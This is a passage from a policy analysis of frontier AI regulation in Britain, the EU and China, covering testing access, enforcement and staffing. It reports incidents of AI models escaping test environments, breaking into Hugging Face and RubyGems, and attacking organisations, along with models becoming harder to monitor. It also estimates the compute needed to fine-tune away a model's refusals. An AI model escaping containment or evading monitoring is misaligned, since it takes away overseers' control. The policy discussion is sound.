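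Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he would legislate within the following year. His modest plan would have turned the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and made AISI independent of ministers. Early in 2025 the government postponed the bill, reportedly to stay aligned with the new Trump administration. By that June Kyle was talking about a broader bill in a later session. It would also cover copyright, which made it harder to pass because artists and technology companies were already fighting over the issue.

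In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government still could not agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised that month that "we will legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). But he was referring to a different law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and mainly tightens security rules for essential services, data centres and IT providers. The government was considering additions to the bill, for example a requirement to report serious AI incidents and near misses.

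A few days later the government proposed a clause that could go much further. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes a clause with that effect, a cyber security law will give Britain the legal power to test frontier models, without the debate that an AI bill would have received.

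On December 6, 2026, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a national law to slow frontier AI. He warned that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He told the BBC that the best models come first from the United States and later from China, and that a legal step that took away Britain's access to them would be "counterproductive" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*).

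This is a reasonable objection to a British ban or pause, since companies would continue their work elsewhere, but it is weaker against what Labour promised in 2024. A duty to let AISI test a model before its British release would burden a developer far less than an order to stop developing it, and most of the leading companies already allow such tests. Reynolds's argument would apply to this duty only if companies would rather leave the British market than be legally required to allow the tests.

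### What AISI's findings have changed

AISI's clearest influence has been on the companies' safeguards. OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that it had changed its filters and enforcement in response. Anthropic said that one bypass found by government testers had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching the fault. These are the companies' own accounts, but they describe specific repairs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release.

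Repairing a product is easier for a company than withdrawing it. Anthropic did restrict Mythos Preview instead of releasing it generally, but it announced the restriction before AISI published anything, so AISI's published findings did not prompt the decision. Those findings later confirmed that there was reason for concern. It is not public whether AISI's private advice influenced the decision.

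The tests have also informed official guidance. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI urged organisations to install security updates, control who has access to their systems and keep proper logs, and it referred them to an existing certification scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre. This advice was familiar, but organisations have more reason to follow it now than they did in 2023. AISI and the Centre have also written together about how defenders can use frontier AI.

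AISI's influence on the government became much more visible on November 30, 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham read a committee of MPs parts of a letter that AISI's directors had written to him the day before (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors believed, while stressing their uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). They also called current safety methods significantly limited and said there was no reliable proof that these methods would work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

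Burnham then proposed four principles for an international agreement: people should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. He set up and chaired a cabinet committee on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), AISI was to publish details of new international standards before the next meeting of the G20, whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027.

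Burnham told the MPs that conversations with other leaders and with AI companies, some of which were worried, had prompted his intervention as well as the letter. The week before, a cyberattack apparently carried out with AI tools had hit the Department for Work and Pensions. The National Cyber Security Centre had received reports of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But a prime minister who wanted to explain the danger could cite scientists employed by the government, which Sunak could not have done in early 2023.

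None of this has yet produced a British statute on frontier models, and Reynolds ruled out a national law six days after Burnham read the letter aloud. The additions to the cyber bill may become the first law that AISI's work has influenced, since AISI is helping the government plan its response to incidents involving AI agents. Until then, Britain resembles the government in the earlier worked example, which pays for testers without being sure that the legislature will act on their warnings.

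### Seventeen days without access

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had tested them. An official explained the request to Politico by saying "they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. Stan reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, and that the company said it was working with the US government to widen access.

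On September 22 Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) called this the second blow to AISI in a month. AISI could still have used the models, but only after release and with their safeguards switched on.

The Trump administration reversed its decision in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption had lasted 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. On October 12 the British government confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models.

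### Voluntary or compulsory access

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI and society, had warned about this weakness in 2024. It argued that a voluntary arrangement lets companies decide what AISI sees and when, and that testing achieves little if nobody can act on a bad result. It wanted AISI to join a regulatory system with legal powers over access and release, in which companies would have to satisfy a regulator before selling a risky product, as drug companies do.

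AISI's early experience supported the criticism. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not given it the pre-release access that Sunak had announced the year before. Dependence on companies for access can also discourage an institute from publishing a harsh report, because it may need the same company's next model a few months later. Companies can restrict what outsiders publish, too. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's report on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

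The government depends on the companies for more than access. HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic are supplying a new public laboratory, which will use AI to detect biological threats, with up to £200 million in credits for their models. The laboratory is separate from AISI and the credits may be good value, but a minister deciding whether to regulate the two companies will know that the government could lose the credits.

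Defenders of the voluntary approach can point to what AISI achieved without a statute. It was testing models within months of its founding, while the promised bill had still not appeared more than two years after the 2024 election. Companies became more cooperative as AISI showed that it could find faults they had missed. By the end of 2024 it had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, in joint exercises with its American counterpart. A willing company may explain how its model works and which instructions bring out its best performance, whereas one under a legal order can send just the required files and leave questions to its lawyers.

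The voluntary approach probably also helped AISI recruit. Many researchers would rather run experiments than prepare enforcement cases, and someone who leaves OpenAI for AISI may want to return one day. This is hard to prove because AISI has never had legal powers, so its recruitment with and without them can't be compared. AISI also offered generous pay, interesting work and a clear mission, which a body with legal powers could offer too.

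The 17 days without access strengthen the case for a statute, but less than they seem to. A British law would most naturally apply to models offered in Britain, and such a law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was available only to American organisations. If a model were on general sale, its developer could obey both governments by delaying the British release until the Americans had finished, which is the loss of access that Reynolds fears. On the other hand, the White House made a request, and a company can refuse a request more easily if it can point to a legal duty in another country. Britain also has more power over some developers, such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

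Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access by having it set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, research ways to verify developers' claims, and help British companies that check AI systems. AISI could do all of this during a dispute with Washington, but none of it would replace early access, which lets AISI ask developers to fix problems before release.

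A narrow statute could keep much of what works now. It might require developers to notify AISI before they release a frontier model in Britain, give it a fixed period for testing, and report important changes afterwards. AISI's researchers would remain free to agree on deeper cooperation with any company that wants it. A separate regulator could enforce the duties so that the researchers would not have to. Kyle's 2024 plan contained the main elements of such a statute, and it would not have required Parliament to decide how safe a model must be, a question Sunak thought nobody yet understood well enough to answer in law.

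## The European Union: a detailed statute first, with its regulator built up afterwards

The European Union passed its law before it had anyone to test advanced AI models. Its AI Act, a statute of 113 articles, came into force on August 1, 2024. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models, had started work only six weeks earlier. Those developers have had binding duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026.

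### A proposal written around uses

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. A chatbot would only have had to tell people that they were talking to a machine.

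The proposal had no rules for a model that could do all of these things. It held the company that sold a system for a stated purpose responsible, and a general-purpose model has no stated purpose. A small firm that built a recruitment tool on another company's model would have had to document training data it had never seen.

The EU's member governments noticed the gap in November 2021, but under their first draft general-purpose systems would mostly have fallen outside the Act. In December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT, they agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to such systems and to leave the details to the Commission. The European Parliament added separate duties for the underlying models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on models and asked for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European developers such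 as Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In December, negotiators agreed on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those with "systemic risk".

The drafters of 2021 missed the technology that now dominates discussion of their law. Eleven months before the proposal, OpenAI had published its results for GPT-3, a model that could translate, write and answer questions. So an expert could have caught the mistake at the time, as with Nevada's definition of a driverless car. Whittlestone and Clark hoped regular measurement would prevent this kind of surprise.

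But the legislature corrected the mistake before the law passed, because negotiations took three years. If they had taken eighteen months, the Act would have contained almost no rules that applied to ChatGPT.

### What the Act requires of developers

The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training used more than 10²³ operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

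The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example if it is very capable or has many users, and can change the threshold by delegated rule. The Commission could therefore apply these duties to a model like DeepSeek-V3 without a new statute, which California could not have done under SB 1047.

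The drafters also specified that compute used to generate synthetic training text counts towards the threshold, so a company can't lower its total by having a large model write the text for a small one.

The Act requires evaluations that use "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it does not specify which tests a developer must run, how long they should take or what result would be too dangerous. No such protocols existed in 2024, and the legislature left it to others to define a good evaluation.

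### The Code of Practice

Work on a Code of Practice began on September 30, 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society, as Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice* reports. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the drafts and revised them after each round of comments. They included Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, Rishi Bommasani, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *From Principles to Rules*. The Commission published the final version on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties began.

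Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the duties it covers either way. A developer that signs can show that it meets them by following the Code, while one that doesn't sign has to convince the AI Office in some other way.

Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer first writes a framework that explains how it will measure risk and how much it will accept. It then examines each model for four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its testers need enough time, computing power and access to bring out the model's full abilities. The developer must normally also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless it can't find qualified ones or has already shown a similar model to be safe.

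By the time it releases a model, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report with the test results, the safeguards and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable. This is close to the safety case that Schuett and colleagues proposed. The developer must update the report when the model or its risks change significantly. If something goes seriously wrong, it must file a first report within days, for example two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

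Developers still make most of the important judgements. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) objects that the Office enforces definitions that companies partly set for themselves. One company might decide that a model is safe after ten failed attempts at an attack, and another after a thousand. Martino Lena wants a public list of such choices rather than a single required answer, so that each company has to disclose what it means by "safe", what it counts as a conclusive test and when it stops testing. That would make reports easier to compare, though officials would still have to know enough to say that ten attempts are too few.

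By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. Meta must still meet the Act's duties, but the Office has to assess its compliance without the Code's common format.

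### When a modified model counts as a new one

Companies constantly modify models. A bank may train an open-weight model on its own documents, and a developer may release several improved versions of a model in a year. The law has to settle who is responsible for each modified model and whether it counts as a new model with a new set of duties.

Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the firm doesn't know the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. A firm that becomes a provider this way has duties only for what it changed. The Commission expected few modifications to need that much computation, which spares the many businesses that adapt models in harmless ways from a provider's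 duties.

This test can miss a modification that could make a model much more dangerous. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so a firm that modifies it becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses about 1.3 × 10²⁵. Training it on 10 million tokens of text chosen to remove its refusals would take, by the usual formula, 6 × 405 billion × 10 million, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is roughly one five-hundred-thousandth of the threshold, so whoever did it would not become a provider. A capability test would catch the change, but only if the AI Office knew about the modified model and had people to run the test.

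The guidelines count a developer's updates to its own model as part of the same model's life, which begins with the first large training run. The developer's duties therefore continue through every update, and it can't escape them by calling a release a minor revision. However, the Act gives developers until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025. A company could argue that its latest release is only an update of an old model and still falls under that model's grace period. The law firm WSGR advises developers to work out which of their models the rules already cover and to document their reasoning.

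### The AI Office's powers

Since August 2, 2026, the Office has been able to demand documents and information, obtain access to a model for testing, and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. WSGR points out that giving inaccurate information or refusing access to a model can also lead to a fine.

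The Office may also have independent experts test a model on its behalf. The procedure for this came into force on August 10, eight days after the powers did. It covers the technical means a company must use to give access, how the Commission selects experts and how a company can answer preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the regulation, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

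These powers differ from the access that Britain's AI Security Institute negotiates. The Act lets the Commission test a model when the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies, or to investigate a possible systemic risk. It doesn't require developers to submit every frontier model for a few weeks of testing before release, and the Office usually learns about a new model from the developer's own report.

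The Office also prefers to start informally. It says its first tool is "technical compliance dialogues", in effect conversations between its staff and a company's, and it would use formal powers if these fail. This is sensible for a new regulator with a lot to learn, but outsiders can't see what the Office asked for or what it let pass.

### Hiring people who can test models

In May 2024 the Commission planned to employ more than 140 people in its AI Office, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). About half a year before the model duties began, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted only around 85 staff, about 30 of them working on the Act. He thought the Office needed more than 200. By September 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. In June 2026 it had "more than 140", which met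 the original plan but apparently not the later target of more than 160.

Most of these people do not test models. The Office also promotes AI research and supports businesses, and it has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer. In *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Pisonero Hernández reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that more than 40 people worked in the safety unit. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models.

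*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported at the end of July that the Office was adding another 38 people to monitor AI companies. In late September, the *New York Times* still reported only about 40 people in the safety unit. Either some of the new staff had not yet arrived or many of them were working elsewhere in the Office.

The AI Office has difficulty hiring specialists, partly because of pay. Recent advertisements offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with low taxes, while technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million. The British institute offers specialists more, but the Commission's pay scales make it hard for the AI Office to do the same. The Office can hire only EU citizens, and it faces pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some applicants accept other jobs in the meantime.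 At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025.

Senior posts stayed empty for a long time. The Centre for Future Generations complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the Office had neither a head of AI safety nor a lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after it was created. Applications for the adviser's post closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until late July 2026, just before the enforcement powers took effect.

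The Office had funding of €46.5 million, by the Centre's figures, while the British institute began with £100 million. The Office has tried to make up for its small staff by hiring contractors. In July 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total. Most were to model and test particular dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control, and one was for software to test AI agents. The Office can hire contractors without following the Commission's pay scales and nationality rules, and some of the best evaluators work at small private organisations. But its own staff still have to choose the right tests and notice when a contractor's result is wrong.

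A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts also supports the Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The panel first met only shortly before enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That would be about four times the size of the present safety unit.

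### The first four months of enforcement

The Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until then. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on subjects including security, access for outside testers and the monitoring of models in use. The Commission separately pressed companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

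By then the Office faced a much harder case. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then said that its models had attacked three other organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Yicai.

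The Commission also confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a report the Act required about an earlier escape in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes the case and the legal argument that followed. A duty to report incidents produces no information if a company ignores it and nobody else notices. But it does let the regulator punish the company once the facts come out, which a voluntary arrangement would not.

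On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that companies should get their models under control and that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", as quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). He said recalls were possible in extreme cases. In October Virkkunen announced that the Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report.

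In November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which might open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. By December 6 nobody had reported a compulsory evaluation, a fine or a recall.

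It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. It excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. It doesn't exclude testing "in real world conditions", but the drafters were thinking of planned trials, such as trying out a medical system in a hospital. They had no rule for a laboratory test that reaches real computers by accident. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around the moment of sale, so applying it to unreleased models raises difficult questions.

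The Commission answers that a developer must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On this view, letting a dangerous model loose during a test shows that the developer assessed its risks badly. This reading is reasonable for a model that the company later sells, stronger for one already on sale, and weaker for an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory. A company facing a fine in the hundreds of millions will have good reason to challenge it, so a court may have to decide.

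The drafters left this gap after correcting an earlier one. In 2021 they had considered uses of AI but missed the models themselves, and when they added models in 2023, they still assumed that the danger would begin when a customer got access to one.

Restricting sales would also be an awkward remedy because, as Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin notes, a company can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggests that regulators specify the precautions they expect, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has solved a safety problem. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies so that officials can watch tests as they happen, but the Office would first need to find people for those teams.

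### Late standards and the digital omnibus

The Act's older rules, on high-risk uses, require companies to manage risks, use suitable data and ensure human oversight, but leave the details to technical standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these by the end of April 2025. The committees missed the deadline, and with the main duties due in August 2026, companies did not know in detail what they would have to do. National governments were late too. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which contact point would handle supervision of the AI market, but only eight member states had done so by March 2026.

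In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would start once the standards were ready, or at a final deadline if they were not. The legislature adopted fixed dates instead, which gives businesses more certainty, but the duties could still take effect before good standards are ready.

| Rule | Original date | Date finally adopted |
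|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
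| Enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

The part of the Act that the Commission had planned since 2021 is late, while the part that negotiators added near the end took effect on time. One reason is that the chairs of the Code wrote a usable text in about nine months, while the standards bodies could not finish in two years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standards bodies, because the Code had to suit a few dozen developers and the standards have to work for thousands of products. But it suggests that a statute can safely leave technical detail until later if a specific group with the right expertise has to write it by a set date.

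The omnibus also expanded the AI Office's work to include supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

### Did the law outrun the capacity, or create it?

Critics of the Act have plenty of evidence that the EU legislated before it was ready to enforce the law. For a year developers had duties that nobody could enforce. When enforcement began, about 40 people had to supervise the most advanced AI companies in the world. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* concluded from more than 20 interviews that the Act had gone from blueprint to cautionary tale. Even Voss, who wants strong rules and belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, said that enforcement was not at the level he would like.

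Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. The EU planned the year without enforcement to give companies time to prepare. The high-risk duties were delayed because standards were missing and national governments were slow, and more model testers in Brussels would not have fixed either problem. That delay does show that the legislature set a date before anyone knew how companies should comply.

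Defenders of the Act can reply that the EU would have had little capacity without it. Before the Act, no part of the Commission had the job of testing frontier models. The Act gave the Office its purpose and a deadline for hiring, and led companies to accept a common procedure for safety reports. It also required companies to answer the Office's questions. In the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed European governments, the EU's cybersecurity agency had to rely on Anthropic's offer of access. The Office can now demand access to a model on the EU market. A White House request interrupted Britain's access for 17 days, but such a request could not end the Office's legal right. A developer could still avoid the Office's demand by keeping its model out of Europe.

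The main objection to this defence is that Britain built a larger and better-paid technical team without a statute. But the Commission's pay scales, citizenship rule and slow hiring are older than the AI Act. If the EU had founded a testing institute in 2023 and postponed the law, the institute would have faced the same obstacles unless it was exempted. The legislature could have exempted the Office when it passed the Act, and its failure to do so probably hindered the Office more than passing the law first did.

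The Act created legal access, reporting duties and the Code, but it did much less to create a staff who can check what companies report. In November, three civil society groups, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, made this point in an open letter calling for full enforcement. The signatories noted that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. If the Commission opens formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, it will have to show that their risk assessments were inadequate, and both companies will have far more people than the AI Office who can argue about how to test a model.

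## China: compulsory testing under administrative rules

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to test many generative AI services and file them with the government before releasing them to the public. China introduced this requirement without a general AI statute. The rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, which issued the main ones jointly with several ministries. By the end of April 2026, almost 870 services had completed the process, far more than the number of models Britain's AISI has reported testing. But CAC mostly checks whether a chatbot will produce forbidden content, while AISI tries to find out what a model can do.

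### Agency rules before a statute

CAC began with narrow rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose the news and videos people see. These rules took effect on March 1, 2022, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Rules on "deep synthesis", such as faked voices and video, followed. In April 2023 CAC published draft rules on generative AI, and a significantly revised version took effect on August 15, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023). This took four months, compared with more than three years for the EU's AI Act. The final version covers only services offered to the public, so a laboratory can build a model and use it internally without filing anything.

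CAC could move quickly partly because it already supervised social media, online games and shopping sites, and reused the tools it had developed for them. A service must file if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a test taken from earlier rules on social media. This reuse also helps explain why the filing process is mostly about content.

The general AI law has moved much more slowly. The State Council, China's cabinet, said in 2023 that it would work towards one, but its 2025 legislative plan no longer listed a bill. In March 2026 the head of the national legislature's Standing Committee promised only more research, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). Two months later the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, and the Standing Committee put the subject on its reserve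 list, for review if drafting went well.

On November 3, 2026, an official of the state planning agency said the agency would sum up China's experience of governing AI and speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the remarks, noted that China still had no national AI statute. Three days later, the Standing Committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica. Its only AI item was a treaty setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

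China's closest thing to an AI statute is an article the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the article commits the state in very general terms to supporting AI research and improving risk monitoring and evaluation.

In a 2026 interview with the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报), *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, the lawyer Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences defends passing narrow rules where the need is urgent and leaving a unified law until later. He thinks lawmakers should first understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how the existing rules work, because otherwise a broad law might contain little but vague principles. This resembles the argument for building evaluation capacity before passing detailed legislation, except that Chinese companies have had binding duties all along. Zhi also wants to give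 filing and safety assessment more authority by moving them from agency rules into higher-level law.

### Filing a chatbot

A company in Beijing that wants to offer the public a chatbot built on its own model has to make two filings, one for the algorithm with CAC's central office and one for the service with the provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model usually needs only a simpler local registration.

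The company then tests the chatbot against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard took effect on November 1, 2025, and replaced TC260-003, *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The new standard is formally only a recommendation, but it was written to support filing, so a company that ignored it could expect trouble getting approval.

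The company first samples each source of training data and may not use a source if more than 5% of its material is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and three banks of test questions, updated monthly.

| What the company tests | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Required result |
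|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid 31 listed risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the chatbot should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. The questions the chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, among other subjects, so it has to discuss politics in an acceptable way.

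The company sends its self-assessment to the provincial office with supporting material, including the test questions and the keyword list. Officials also test the models themselves. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that they were putting batches of questions, many about political subjects and President Xi Jinping, to models from ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies. An employee of one company told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear.

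By February 2026, approval in Beijing took an average of two months, after the city began giving applicants individual guidance, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). After approval, the company must display the model's name and filing number, and it should repeat its safety assessment after each important update.

The number of filed services rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, 2025) and 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). CAC also acts against services after launch. By July 2026, the first stage of one campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所.

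### What a pass measures

Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and promoting separatism, but also promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to people's privacy, health or reputation, and wrong or useless answers in fields such as medicine. Many governments would want a chatbot to avoid most of these. Each political or discrimination risk gets at least 50 questions, against 20 for each of the others.

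None of the listed risks concerns help with weapons or cyberattacks. The 2024 document contained a warning to providers to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, or that criminals could use to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of this, and the current standard omits the warning.

An official could still treat bomb-making instructions as content that some other law prohibits. But checking whether a chatbot gives those instructions would test its safeguards, not the model's capabilities. A model that could hack into a bank's computer systems can therefore get a perfect score if it refuses to help, and a much less capable model can fail for repeating a political rumour.

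The pass rates are also easier to meet than they look. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 50 on terrorism, and the chatbot answers all 50 badly. In a typical sample, that lowers its score by 2.5 percentage points, so it can still reach 90%. The standard sets no separate pass mark for each risk, and the company writes the questions. The officials' own questions are probably a bigger obstacle for a company than the published pass rates.

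### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Chinese officials have paid more attention to dangerous capabilities since 2025. That year the government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 warned that terrorists might use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and discussed loss of human control (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). One of its remedies was to keep sensitive material about such weapons out of training data. The framework is guidance and did not add a capability test to the filing process.

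The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, went further in February 2026, when it added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. But official priorities vary. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a separate state-led benchmark aimed at more familiar problems such as data leaks and false answers. AI Safety in China also reports that one major state-affiliated think tank rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, though the think tank's tests found that most coding models were poorly guarded against misuse for cyberattacks.

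China also has a counterpart to the British and American institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which is a network of existing universities and research bodies. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces its origins. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers worldwide, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. None of these bodies decides whether a company may launch a service.

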